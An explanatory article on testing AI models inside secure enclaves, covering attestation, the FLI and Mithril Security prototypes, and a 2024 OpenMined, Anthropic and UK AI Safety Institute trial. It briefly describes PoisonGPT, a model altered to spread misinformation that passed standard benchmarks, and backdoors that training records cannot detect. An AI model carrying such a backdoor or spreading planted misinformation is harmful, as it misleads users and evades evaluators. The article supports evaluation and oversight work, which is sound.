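# Demonstrations of AI model evaluation inside secure enclaves

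## Why test a model inside an enclave, and how does an enclave work?

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor, or a virtual machine running on it, that keeps its memory encrypted so that the machine's operator cannot read it. Companies use enclaves to process sensitive data on computers they do not control, a practice known as confidential computing. Since 2023 several groups have loaded AI models into enclaves and tested them there. The simpler designs hide the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from the outside testers, and the stronger ones also hide the test from the company that owns the model. Nonprofits, government institutes and large developers have taken part, and in 2026 Google let outsiders test its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model this way.

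### The confidentiality problem

Outside evaluators usually test a proprietary model through an interface that the model owner hosts, so their prompts reach the owner's computers in plain text. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the Gemini test, starts from the problem that the owner can therefore read the test. Evaluators may want to prevent this for three reasons. If the prompts end up in training data, later scores mean less. A test of dangerous abilities, for example in cybersecurity, may contain material that should not spread. And an owner that knows exactly what an evaluator measures can tune the model to the measurement. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) compares this to Volkswagen, whose cars recognised the official emissions test from signals such as the position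 of the steering wheel and ran their emission controls properly only then. The paper adds that an AI developer would hardly need such detection software, since it keeps control of the model and usually knows about every test.

The evaluator could avoid all this by running the model on its own machines. This is easy with an open-weight model, which anyone can download. With a proprietary model, the owner would have to hand over the weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Some evaluators do get direct access to weights, but Trask and colleagues report that these evaluators tend to have close ties to the owner, such as being its employees. They know of no case in which an owner gave an outsider unprotected frontier weights so that the outsider could keep a benchmark secret.

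The remaining option is to rely on the model owner's promises. An owner can sign a contract or offer "zero data retention", meaning that it does not log what customers send. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that outsiders could verify such a policy, and they find it unclear whether evaluators are offered it. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, already act on that kind of doubt. They keep one test set fully private and use a separate "semi-private" set for models behind commercial interfaces, accepting that it may leak. OpenAI's o3 model was tested on the semi-private set. A company that meant to honour its contract could still leak a test by accident if a stray log ended up in a later training run.

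Model owners describe the problem in much the same way. Google researchers Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that high-stakes outside tests used to require either the evaluator to hand over its prompts or the owner to hand over its weights. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* claims more broadly that every AI evaluation before the Gemini test left one side carrying the risk. That is too strong, because testing an open model on a public benchmark puts nobody's secrets at risk, but it fits cases where both sides have something to lose.

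Bucknall and colleagues define the problem precisely. Let $P_M$ be the information that the model owner $M$ wants to keep private and $R_M$ the information it requires from the other side, and define $P_E$ and $R_E$ likewise for the evaluator $E$. A mutual privacy problem exists when $P_M \cap R_E$ and $P_E \cap R_M$ are both non-empty. $P_M \cap R_E$ can include weights, internal activations, architecture and training data. The contents of $P_E \cap R_M$ are less obvious, because an owner has no real need to read the test questions. The owner wants assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed bounds and leaks nothing, and the easy way to get it is to watch the evaluator work, which exposes the questions. So mutual secrecy, in which the evaluator does not see the weights and the owner does not see the test, only works if the owner can get its assurance some other way.

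Hiding the test from the model's owner may make for a worse test. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who, after reading an audit by the evaluator now called METR, realised that they could have helped it find more concerning behaviour had they known its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that owners can give evaluators more access and information instead, and that independence is worth some rediscovery of known facts. This reply seems stronger for a fixed list of questions, which loses its value once the owner has seen it, than for open-ended probing, where the owner's knowledge of its model helps most.

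Bucknall and colleagues also consider a neutral intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it may know. But the owner would have to give up some control to this person, and both sides would have to believe the intermediary is neutral. An enclave is an attempt to use hardware to do the intermediary's job.

### What a leaked test does to a score

Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. To measure its effect, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained language models of 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on text containing from zero to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed near the baseline. At around a hundred copies, they jumped to the ceiling. When the team reworded the problems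 or changed only the numbers, scores fell back to those of the clean models, because the contaminated models had memorised solutions without learning mathematics they could apply to the altered problems.

These models are tiny by current standards, and a hundred copies is a lot. Further training on fresh data also weakened the effect. So the experiment does not show how much one accidental leak would raise a frontier model's score, although the advantage from a given number of copies grew with model size. Leaks at a later stage of training need fewer repetitions to raise scores. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.47% on six benchmarks after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.27% when the fine-tuning data contained three copies of the benchmarks.

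An enclave can stop only the leaks that happen through testing. It doesn't help with questions that are already on the web, and it doesn't stop a developer from testing many versions of a model and publishing the best score. That is selective reporting, a different problem from contamination. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta models in a single month on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard.

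### From the chip's keys to the released data

*Security for AI with Confidential Computing* (Bursell, 2025) uses an example to show why encryption alone is not enough. One person asks another to run a program in an enclave because she does not trust him to leave it alone, and he reports that he has done so. Since she does not trust him, she cannot rely on his word that the enclave exists. She needs evidence that he could not have made up, which has to come from the hardware.

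At the factory, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, and the chip derives a private signing key and a matching public key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the public keys so that anyone can check whether a signature comes from a genuine chip. If the secrets leak from the chip, or if the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to sign its certificates, a forged signature will look like a real one.

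The chip creates a separate key for the memory each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. It encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that this protects the data even if someone has compromised the underlying operating system. An operator who inspects the memory sees only encrypted data. Software inside the enclave also encrypts data on the disk, using keys that exist only in the protected memory. Since large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), an enclave for AI generally needs a GPU with these features alongside the main processor.

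Encryption keeps the operator from reading the enclave's memory, but not from loading a different program than the one promised. Measurement addresses the second problem. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fixed-length string that a computer can calculate quickly from a file of any size, but that nobody can practically turn back into the file. The same file always gives the same hash, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. For example, HAVAL, an old hash function that is no longer secure, turns "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a string that begins b89c551c. Changing "dog" to "cog" gives a string that begins 60983bb8.

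The enclave's software loads in layers, and each layer hashes the next one before handing control to it. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* describes the system that Google used for the Gemini test, in which these hashes, called measurements, cover the early boot software, then the core of the operating system, then the container that holds the program. The measurements go into a register that software can extend but not overwrite. A new measurement $m$ changes the register's value from $r$ to $H(r \,\|\, m)$, the hash of the old value joined to the new measurement. A tampered layer cannot erase its own measurement, because the layer beneath recorded it before the tampered layer ran. Amazon's equivalent also hashes parts of the software separately, so a mismatch shows where the change lies. For a sample "hello world" program, AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists one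 hash for the whole enclave image, one for the kernel and start-up code, and one for the application.

The processor then signs the measurements with keys backed by its vendor, and the result is the attestation. In the design of Trask and colleagues, the attestation also contains a random number and a public key. The person requesting the attestation chooses the random number, which stops the operator from replaying an attestation from before he changed the software. The enclave generates the public key when it starts, and the requester uses that key to set up the encrypted connection, so the data can only reach the enclave she has just checked.

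She checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares each measurement with the value she expects. She sends her data only if both checks pass.

A hash alone shows that an enclave is running some fixed piece of software, but not what the software does. The expected values therefore usually come from a reproducible build. The developers publish the source code and arrange the build so that anyone who repeats it gets a bit-for-bit identical file, and therefore the same hash. Users can rebuild the software themselves or leave it to someone they trust. Trask and colleagues note that a single honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

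The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. A flaw in any layer can undo the protection. Attestation uses a hash to identify the code a machine loaded, but it does not detect flaws in that code. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that still accepts remote logins, which would let an administrator change the code after the attestation has been sent. Google's version therefore disables remote login, runs a single container and then shuts down. The lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, are closed-source, and nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild them. Users have to trust the manufacturer for these layers, as they already do when they accept its signature.

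The machine's settings need checking too. According to Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions*, NVIDIA's GPUs have a developer mode that works like the confidential mode but disables its security protections, and data owners can write a condition that rules it out. On Amazon's system, an enclave in debug mode produces measurements that are all zeros, which cannot match the expected values.

### A changed file

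In Google's tutorial for programmers, *Secure shared data in use with Confidential Space*, two invented banks, Primus Bank and Secundus Bank, want to know which customers they share without showing each other their customer lists. Primus writes a small program to compare the lists and stores the program in its own online repository. Secundus inspects the program, notes its hash, and sets a rule that only an enclave running a program with exactly this hash may access and decrypt Secundus's encrypted list. The program then runs and outputs the names of four shared customers.

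Suppose Primus secretly edits the program to copy the whole Secundus list into storage that Primus owns. The edit changes the file's hash. When the enclave presents its attestation and requests access to the list, the new hash does not match the one in the rule, so the request fails and the edited program runs without any data from Secundus.

The rule has to identify the program by its hash because Primus controls the repository and could give a new file the old name, but not the old hash. Google's tutorial describes the edited program without running it. It demonstrates a refusal with a change of contract instead. Primus stops accepting the account that Secundus uses, and the unaltered original program fails with a message that the credential has been rejected. Both cases use the same kind of check, which can cover who runs a program and in what environment, as well as which program it is.

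### Two users, one enclave

On its own, the hardware protects a single customer from the company that runs the computer. That customer chooses the software, so she has no reason to distrust it. But a model test has two customers who put their secrets into the same enclave, and the program inside can read both sets.

In 1982 Andrew Yao, in *Protocols for Secure Computations*, asked how two millionaires could find out who is richer without learning anything else about each other's wealth. His solution used cryptography and no special hardware. Suppose Alice has $i$ million and Bob has $j$ million, where $i$ and $j$ are whole numbers from 1 to 10. Bob picks a random number $x$, encrypts it with Alice's public key to get $k$, and sends her $k - j + 1$. Alice decrypts that number and the nine that follow it. The $j$-th result is $x$, but she can't tell which result that is. She reduces all ten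 results modulo a prime, adds 1 to every entry after the $i$-th, and sends Bob the list and the prime. If entry $j$ equals $x$ modulo the prime, Alice has at least as much as Bob; otherwise, Bob is richer. He then tells her the answer.

This protocol requires no trust in any chip manufacturer, but the amount of communication grows with the range of possible fortunes. Yao also proved that a protocol exists for any such two-party function. The communication it needs grows with the size of the circuit that computes the function, and a circuit for a large language model would be enormous.

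According to Trask and colleagues, the enclave version uses far fewer resources. One millionaire launches an enclave with a short open-source program that takes each millionaire's balance, outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check the attestation before sending their balances.

Both millionaires need to check the program before entering their balances. If one of them launched a program that prints the two balances side by side, the memory would still be encrypted, the cloud operator would still learn nothing, and the attestation would still be genuine. The other would know to withhold her balance only if she had read the program and compared its hash with the one in the attestation. Even a program that only compares the balances leaks information if it can run repeatedly. A millionaire who can enter a new made-up balance each time can halve the range containing the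 other's fortune with every run, so twenty runs narrow it to about a millionth of its original size. Approving the code therefore also means agreeing on how often it runs, what it outputs, and who receives the output.

In a model test, each side supplies code as well as data. The model owner's inference code, which runs the weights to produce answers, could write the evaluator's prompts to a log. The evaluator's code, which poses the questions and scores the answers, could copy the weights into the results. Each side therefore has to approve the other's code before anything runs. Unlike the millionaires' program, though, this code may itself contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party black out the sensitive parts, provided the hidden lines call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This works only for sensitive code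 that can be written with those functions.

### Four questions for every demonstration

The trials differ considerably in what they protected and from whom, and readers cannot infer any of the following from the word "enclave" in a project's description.

- Did the setup hide the weights from the evaluator? Here it helps to ask what else came out. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, which evaluators like to have for statistical reasons, can be enough to work out undisclosed details of its architecture.

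- Did it hide the test from the model owner? That includes the model's answers and the scoring code as well as the prompts, since the answers can give away what the questions were. It also makes a difference whether the test was a real secret or a public dataset standing in for one.

- Could someone forge the result? If the enclave signs the score with a key that its attestation covers, a third party can check which code produced it. If one of the participants simply announces the score, readers depend on that participant's honesty, however good the encryption was.

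- Is the tested model tied to the one in use? Bucknall and colleagues warn that an owner could submit one version for testing and sell another. A hash of the weights fixes which file went through the test. To connect that file to the service that customers use, somebody has to be able to check the same hash there, and an ordinary commercial interface gives them no means of doing it.

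## What did the Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security build?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and Mithril Security, a Paris startup that specialised in enclaves, built two open-source prototypes together. AIGovTool, from November 2023, lets customers run a model on their own machines without being able to copy it. AICert, from July 2024, produces a signed record of how a developer fine-tuned a model (trained an existing model further on a smaller set of data). In the published accounts of both projects, no outside evaluator tested a model for safety, but such a test could use the prototypes to hide a model's weights and prove the model's origin.

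### AIGovTool, a model on loan

The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes an "AI custodian" leasing a powerful model to an "AI borrower", which wants to run it on its own computers. If the custodian shipped the model without protection, the borrower could copy the weights unnoticed. The custodian therefore wants weights the borrower cannot read, usage records it cannot fake, and an off-switch it cannot remove. FLI imagines the United States leasing advanced models to its allies on these terms.

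The Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security built on BlindAI, a program Mithril Security had published in 2022 for running models in enclaves. BlindAI uses Intel SGX, the enclave technology in some Intel processors. Mithril Security designed it for machines whose operating system might be hostile, so it also suits a lease, where the borrower controls the operating system.

Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* explains how AIGovTool enforces the lease. The demonstration used COVIDNet, a model that checks chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19. The custodian gives the borrower a server program with no model in it. When the borrower starts the program, it sends an attestation to the custodian's server. If the attestation passes the custodian's checks, the custodian sends the weights over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave, so the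 borrower never holds them in readable form.

For the usage records, the custodian sets in advance how many queries the borrower can run. Before running each query, the enclave checks with the custodian's server that the borrower has queries left. If not, the model stays idle until the custodian grants more. The borrower can't delete this check, because the custodian would not send the weights to an edited program.

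The custodian wanted to know how much computing the borrower does, but the demonstration counted queries. This makes little difference with COVIDNet, since every query takes about the same amount of computing. But one question to a language model can take thousands of times more computing than another, so a custodian would have to count something else, such as the amount of text processed. The custodian also can't tell from a quota what the borrower does with the model. Mithril Security introduces the project with worries about cyberattacks and disinformation, and a borrower could do a fair amount of either without exceeding its quota.

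The off-switch relies on the same check. If the custodian shuts down its server, the enclave gets no approval and every further query fails. Disconnecting the machine from the network also blocks approval. Restarting the program doesn't help the borrower either, because it starts without a model and needs the custodian to send one again. However, a fault at the custodian's end also stops an honest borrower's work. Mithril Security compares the enclave to digital rights management, which publishers use to stop people copying films and e-books.

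An evaluator could take the borrower's place and run its tests on its own machine, so its prompts would not have to pass through the model owner's computers. But the custodian supplies the code in the enclave, and the enclave keeps a connection open to the custodian's server. A dishonest custodian could use that connection to collect the prompts. In the published workflow, only the custodian checks an attestation. AIGovTool's source code is public, so an evaluator could inspect it and check the measurement too, but FLI and Mithril Security did not demonstrate this.

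FLI acknowledged that the prototype was not necessarily ready for use, because it ran on Intel's general-purpose processors, which are slow for AI, and because specific hardware attacks still needed mitigation. According to Mithril Security's documentation, SGX also limits an enclave's memory and works poorly with other devices such as GPUs. In mid-2024, Raphaël Millet, one of the company's founders, wrote in *Mithril Security Summer Update* that using BlindAI with large language models was "quite unrealistic" because of these limits.

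Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi (2023), at the security company Quarkslab, audited BlindAI and found one low-severity vulnerability and seven minor weaknesses, none of which they judged exploitable. The vulnerability let someone overload the server's memory by sending it several models. One weakness was that the program used zero instead of a fresh random number when requesting a signed attestation. Millet later wrote that the audit had found no vulnerabilities, which is slightly too generous. The auditors did not examine the program on the user's side, and warned that attackers could get in through it. The audit also did not cover the query limit and off-switch that AIGovTool added.

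### AICert, a record of how a model was made

AIGovTool hides a finished model but gives no evidence of how it was trained. Mithril Security's PoisonGPT project had shown in 2023 that this can be a problem. The company altered an open model, GPT-J-6B, to spread misinformation and uploaded it to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Millet recalls in *AICert v1.0* that standard benchmarks did not reveal the change.

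In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) explain why outsiders cannot check a model's origin with a reproducible build, as they could with ordinary software. Two training runs with identical code and data can produce different weights, and repeating a large run would be very expensive anyway. Outsiders therefore need a trustworthy record made during training.

They propose an AI bill of materials. A software bill of materials lists a program's components, and companies use it to check, for example, whether they depend on one with a known flaw. The AI version also covers the training data, the training procedure and the resulting weights. A developer who writes the list by hand can lie, so AICert generates it during training and has a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) sign it. A TPM is a security chip, present in most servers, that stores hashes in registers and signs them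 with a key that outsiders cannot copy.

Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* and Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* describe the process, which goes roughly as follows:

1. AICert starts a virtual machine from a fixed disk image that anyone can inspect. As the machine starts, hashes of its firmware and operating system go into the TPM's registers.
2. AICert downloads the base model and the training data, and records their hashes in register 14.
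3. An open-source program called Axolotl fine-tunes the model.
4. AICert hashes the new weights and records the result in register 8.
5. The TPM signs the contents of the registers, and the developer receives the signed record.

Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023), the project's code repository, includes an example that fine-tunes TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, on a small public set of instructions and answers. The example runs on a machine with an NVIDIA A100 GPU, rented from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The developer must specify the exact versions of the model and dataset. Axolotl, the fine-tuning software, has no outside connection while it runs, so it cannot fetch a different model or extra data.

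The TPM signs whatever hashes the software gives it. Malicious software could record the hash of one dataset, train on another, and still get a genuine signature. The hashes from step 1 rule this out, because they identify the software that did the recording. AICert compares them automatically with known values. The data and the weights differ from run to run, so AICert has no known values for them, and users have to compare those hashes themselves.

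If everything matches, the record proves that a particular program produced these weights by fine-tuning a particular base model on particular data. Altering the weights afterwards changes their hash. The record's figure for the amount of computing is weaker evidence, because the training software reports it and the chip does not measure it.

AICert's record alone cannot confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only under certain conditions, although Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could confirm this. Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* warns users that AICert does not inspect the code or the data for such threats. Somebody else has to do that, and the record only assures them that they are inspecting the right files. The record also starts with the base model, so if someone had planted a backdoor in TinyLlama during its original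 training, AICert would record the compromised model's hash without detecting the backdoor.

### Why the security chip does not hide anything

A TPM works alongside the main processor and handles only hashes, keys and signatures. The training data and the weights move between the machine's memory and its processors without passing through the TPM, so it cannot encrypt them. Memory encryption needs hardware on that path, and SGX puts it in the processor. AICert has no equivalent, so anyone who can read the machine's memory can read the data and the weights, even while the TPM produces valid signatures. Millet accordingly listed unprotected input data among AICert's limitations.

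Mithril Security called the AICert machines "enclaves", although they are not enclaves in the usual sense because their memory is not encrypted. The company used TPMs because it wanted to work with GPUs. Millet writes that no NVIDIA GPU with confidential computing was available when the company began redesigning its software for GPUs in 2023. The company therefore built a workaround with TPMs for BlindLlama, the GPU-based successor to BlindAI. AICert also uses TPMs.

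The TPM in AICert is also virtual. Azure provides it as a service, so users have no chip to inspect. Mithril Security therefore includes the cloud provider among the parties that users have to trust. Users have to trust the provider with the training process as well as the signatures, because an operator with access to unencrypted memory could change the weights halfway through training, and AICert would then hash the altered weights without detecting the change.

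Aguirre and Millet list further limits. AICert worked only for fine-tuning, only with data publicly available online, and only on Azure. It could not detect poisoned models or datasets, and nobody outside the project had audited it or tested its robustness. Mithril Security told users not to use it in production. The missing encryption did little harm in the demonstration because TinyLlama and its training data were already public, but it would matter for a company with a secret model.

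### Components without an evaluation

Aguirre and Millet worried that developers could train models on the questions used in safety tests, or get approval for one model and then release another. With a complete record of the training data, an auditor could search for test questions. AICert, however, would let the auditor search only the fine-tuning data, and the base model may already have been trained on the questions. Mithril Security also planned to bind a model's weights to its results on specific benchmarks, a feature the documentation lists as "coming soon".

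An evaluator could have combined AIGovTool and AICert, using AIGovTool to test a model without seeing its weights and an AICert record to check which training run had produced those weights. The evaluator and the model owner would still have needed a way to approve each other's code and to sign the score. FLI and Mithril Security did not publish a combined version, and they do not appear to have worked on a third project together.

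### What became of the tools

Development of both prototypes stopped soon after their release. Mithril Security last changed AIGovTool's public code on 30 November 2023, the day FLI announced it, judging by repository data from April 2025. The company also stopped maintaining BlindAI, whose code last changed in March 2024. In mid-2024 Millet still planned to make AIGovTool work with GPUs by the end of the year, and to add shared ownership of models and a switch that slows a model down. He also wanted to add protection for AICert's input data within twelve months. Aguirre and Millet had announced support for Azure's confidential GPUs as the next step. But as of May 2025, AICert's public code had last changed on 25 June 2024, a month before FLI presented the project.

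By then Mithril Security had turned to LaVague, a framework for AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. H, a French company that develops such agents, acquired Mithril Security in spring 2025, according to French Tech Journal's *La Machine #29* (2025); Dealroom dates the purchase to May. In August 2025 RAND still listed AICert among confidential computing products, noting that it was under development and unsuitable for production.

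Other groups have continued to work on the AI bill of materials. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents an open-source training platform that generates one automatically, and repeats the argument that a list is of little use without some guarantee that it is accurate. In May 2026 the G7 (2026) published guidance on the minimum contents of such a list, in addition to those for ordinary software.

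## What happened in the 2024 test by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute?

In 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute ran the institute's test questions on Anthropic's model inside a secure enclave, after both had approved the code. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and the institute is a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute. The software, PySyft, came from OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops tools for analysing data without seeing them. OpenMined had been working with the British government since 2023 as one of eleven partners of the Frontier AI Taskforce, the institute's predecessor.

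In late 2024, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues described the test in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Neither the model nor the questions were secret. The participants mainly wanted to know whether two organisations could agree on a computation and enforce the agreement, both in a reasonable time. As far as they knew, nobody had used NVIDIA's H100 enclaves for an AI evaluation between two organisations before.

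### Mock data and approval

PySyft's basic procedure does not need an enclave. OpenMined's *Propose the Research Study*, part of a tutorial, explains it with two invented people. Owen manages a laboratory with a breast cancer dataset that Rachel wants to study. He puts the data on a server, which PySyft calls a Datasite, with a mock version that has the same format but made-up values. Rachel can read only the mock version. She writes a short program that trains a classifier and returns two accuracy scores, and tests it on the mock data until it works.

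Rachel then submits the program to Owen as a code request. An input policy fixes which data the program may use, and an output policy can limit how often it runs, which would stop the repeated guessing in the millionaires' example. When Rachel tries to run her program on the real data before Owen approves it, PySyft returns an error. In the next part of OpenMined's tutorial, *Review Code Request*, Owen reads the program and runs it on the mock data, then on the real data, before approving it.

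The French video platform Dailymotion had used PySyft in a similar way in 2023. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025), outside researchers wrote their code using mock data, and Dailymotion reviewed it before it ran on the company's records. The researchers found that Dailymotion's recommendation algorithms did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Only Dailymotion's approval was needed because no other party had confidential information to protect.

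A model test with a private benchmark has two owners, one with the model and the other with the questions, so neither can run the test code on the real assets before approving it. They have to decide from the code and how it behaves on mock data. They also need to run it somewhere neither can look into, so OpenMined added an enclave.

### Three servers

Anthropic and the institute each set up a cluster with at least two worker machines, 8 processors and 16 GB of memory. Each cluster ran a Datasite that held the organisation's own asset and a mock version of it. For its asset, Anthropic used GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, as a stand-in for its own unreleased models. The institute used five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology problems and solutions written by GPT-4. The full set has 20,000 problems, according to AlphaNeural.

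The third server was the enclave, a confidential container on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It combined AMD's SEV-SNP, which encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine, with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Microsoft had announced a preview of these machines only in November 2023, in *Azure confidential VMs with NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPUs*.

Adding a GPU to an enclave is awkward because the main processor blocks the GPU from reading the enclave's memory. NVIDIA gets around this with a driver inside the enclave that encrypts data and puts it in unprotected memory the GPU can read. The GPU decrypts the data on arrival. Commands to the GPU take the same route. The H100 does not encrypt its own memory, which sits in the same package as the chip. NVIDIA considers that memory safe from everyday physical attack tools.

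The enclave therefore needed two attestations, one for the AMD side and one for the GPU. Services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA checked them. Trask and colleagues write that participants don't necessarily have to trust these two companies, since anyone can run such a service. This is true of the checking, but participants would still have to trust AMD and NVIDIA as the chipmakers, whichever service they used.

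Once the three servers were running, the participants connected them. Each connection needed a change to the firewall rules and approval from the organisations at both ends.

### From mock questions to a result

A researcher from either organisation could now look at the mock assets on both Datasites. A mock row of the benchmark might have the same columns as a real row but contain an invented question. This hides the real questions but reveals their format, so an evaluator with a sensitive format would have to disguise that too.

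The researcher writes the test in Python against the mock assets. According to Beers and Toner, the institute provided this code in the 2024 test. The code fed the biology questions to the model. Trask and colleagues did not try existing software packages for more elaborate tests, such as the institute's Inspect, because they expected the packages to fit easily into the procedure.

The researcher then submits the code with its policies, and staff at both organisations review it. If they are satisfied, they approve and sign all the code the enclave will run. They do this without seeing the other side's weights or questions. PySyft also gives both sides a log of everything done in the project. The software automatically checks the enclave's attestation before any operation, and each organisation can check for itself that the measurements match the values it expects.

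Anthropic's reviewers had to make sure the code would not copy the weights into the results. PySyft let the researcher import any third-party Python package, which was convenient but made the reviewers' job harder, because one harmless-looking line can call thousands of lines that someone else wrote.

Once both organisations have approved, the researcher starts the run. Each Datasite sends its real asset to the enclave through an encrypted channel, and the enclave runs the code. In the 2024 test, only the researcher who had started the run received the result. The enclave then deleted whatever was left and shut down. Both sides had agreed on the software containing the clean-up instructions, and the attestation covered it, so neither side had to rely on the other's assurance that the data had been deleted.

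### Where the 28 minutes went

The participants took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write the test, approve it and get the result, with everyone on the same call. Moving the assets into the enclave, running the code and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total. The participants spent the rest of the time preparing the computation and reaching agreement.

Trask and colleagues conclude that future research should look for ways to shorten the time people spend on the process. The 4% figure is weaker support for this than it looks, because the computation was so small. The full CAMEL-bio set has 4,000 times as many rows as the sample, and any model worth testing for dangerous abilities is far larger than GPT-2. If people took as long as before but the run took an hour, the machines would account for more than two thirds of the total time.

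It seems right not to count that hour of computing as time added by the enclave, since an evaluator has to spend it either way. The added time seems to come from encryption and joint approval, but the test measured neither separately. Evaluators who use an ordinary commercial interface also discuss their plans with the model owner, and nobody timed such a discussion for comparison. To measure the slowdown from encryption, the participants would have needed to run the same test with the enclave's protections switched off, which they did not do.

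Trask and colleagues state that GPU enclaves reduce performance by less than 5%, and they attribute the 71 seconds to immature software. But they took the 5% figure from a separate benchmark study by Zhu, Deng and colleagues, *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024). Their later report on the Gemini test cites an NVIDIA post for the same figure, but the post does not contain it. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports larger losses of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models.

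Beers and Toner write that the 2024 evaluation took "under two hours" once the model and dataset were in the enclave. That is technically consistent with 71 seconds, but it would be an odd way to describe so short a time. They may have meant a longer session or a different run.

The 28 minutes also exclude everything that happened before the call, including setting up the clusters and the enclave and getting each organisation's permission for its staff to take part. Trask and colleagues planned to judge the method partly by how long each organisation needed to collect these permissions, but they published no figure. If a valuable model were at stake, getting permission could easily take longer than the call. The Gemini report names legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck and refers to the 2024 test, although the 2024 timing did not include any legal work.

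It is hard to say whether a realistic test would lengthen or shorten the 27 minutes. Anthropic's reviewers had no reason to search the code for hidden tricks, since the worst it could do was leak a model that anyone can download. Reviewers protecting a proprietary model would need longer. But this was a first attempt, and two organisations that test regularly could save time by reusing code they had already approved.

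### The lock icon

The participants saw a lot of technical detail and said they would have preferred less. On the call, they brought up the lock icon that web browsers show for an encrypted connection. The browser checks a chain of certificates in the background, and the user sees only the icon. They wanted an equally simple way to confirm that a result came from a properly protected enclave.

Software can do much of this, because comparing a measurement with its expected value is mechanical. But somebody has to decide what the expected values are. Browsers come with a list of certificate issuers that the browser's makers trust, and an icon for enclaves would need a similar list of approved software. An icon also could not show Anthropic whether the institute's code was acceptable. Fraudulent websites can have a lock icon too, since it shows only that the connection is encrypted. So an icon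 would save the participants from comparing hashes, but they would still have to read the code. In the Gemini report, two years later, Trask and colleagues still describe something like the lock icon as a long-term goal.

OpenMined had heard similar complaints before the test. In *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a designer who led work on PyGrid, an earlier OpenMined platform, recounts interviews and workshops held between 2021 and 2023 with AI labs, campaign groups, policy advisers and academics. Many participants were keen on enclaves but struggled to understand what the security guarantees meant for them and how the agreed rules would be enforced. The designer sketched one page where each party could read the purpose of a computation, discuss it and vote on it, and another that explained to non-technical staff what the computation would do with their data. These ideas later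 fed into the 2024 test. The account gives no figures, and the designer is describing their own work, but it makes it less likely that the comments about the lock icon reflected only one group's experience.

### Stand-ins for secrets

The institute's questions and Anthropic's model were both available to download, so no secrets depended on the enclave, and nobody reported trying to break into it. The test is therefore good evidence that the software worked from start to finish and that people from two organisations could follow the procedure, but poor evidence that either organisation would have trusted the procedure with something valuable. OpenMined wrote in 2026 that the test had produced useful feedback but had not protected two organisations' actual secrets, the central milestone, which it reached only with the Gemini test.

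The participants were not trying to learn about the safety of GPT-2, and they did not publish its score. Five questions would have been too few to assess its safety. If each answer is either right or wrong, one lucky guess raises the score by 20 percentage points.

Real assets would also have exposed some gaps in the design. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which did not matter for GPT-2 but would matter for a commercial model. Bucknall and colleagues criticise the test for this and for covering only benchmarking. An evaluator who wants to examine a model's internal activations, for example, would learn little from a test in which the model only answers questions. OpenMined was already working on a way to limit what the researcher sees, called deferred execution. The researcher describes the operations without seeing all of the model's internal structure, and the enclave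 later runs them on the real model.

Anthropic could not see the institute's questions, but Beers and Toner note that it could see the code that sent them to the model, so the institute too would have revealed any clever method in that code. OpenMined was developing a way for researchers to hide their code as well.

Beers and Toner wrote that OpenMined had already dealt with the fundamental research problems and that extending the method to larger models was a matter of engineering, though a lot of it. Trask and colleagues, who ran the test, were more cautious. The largest models run on many GPUs at once, and an observer who can time the messages between the GPUs might learn something about the model even if every message is encrypted. They listed this as a problem that still needs research. They also did not know how two organisations would share the cost of a large cluster or keep track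 of a long run.

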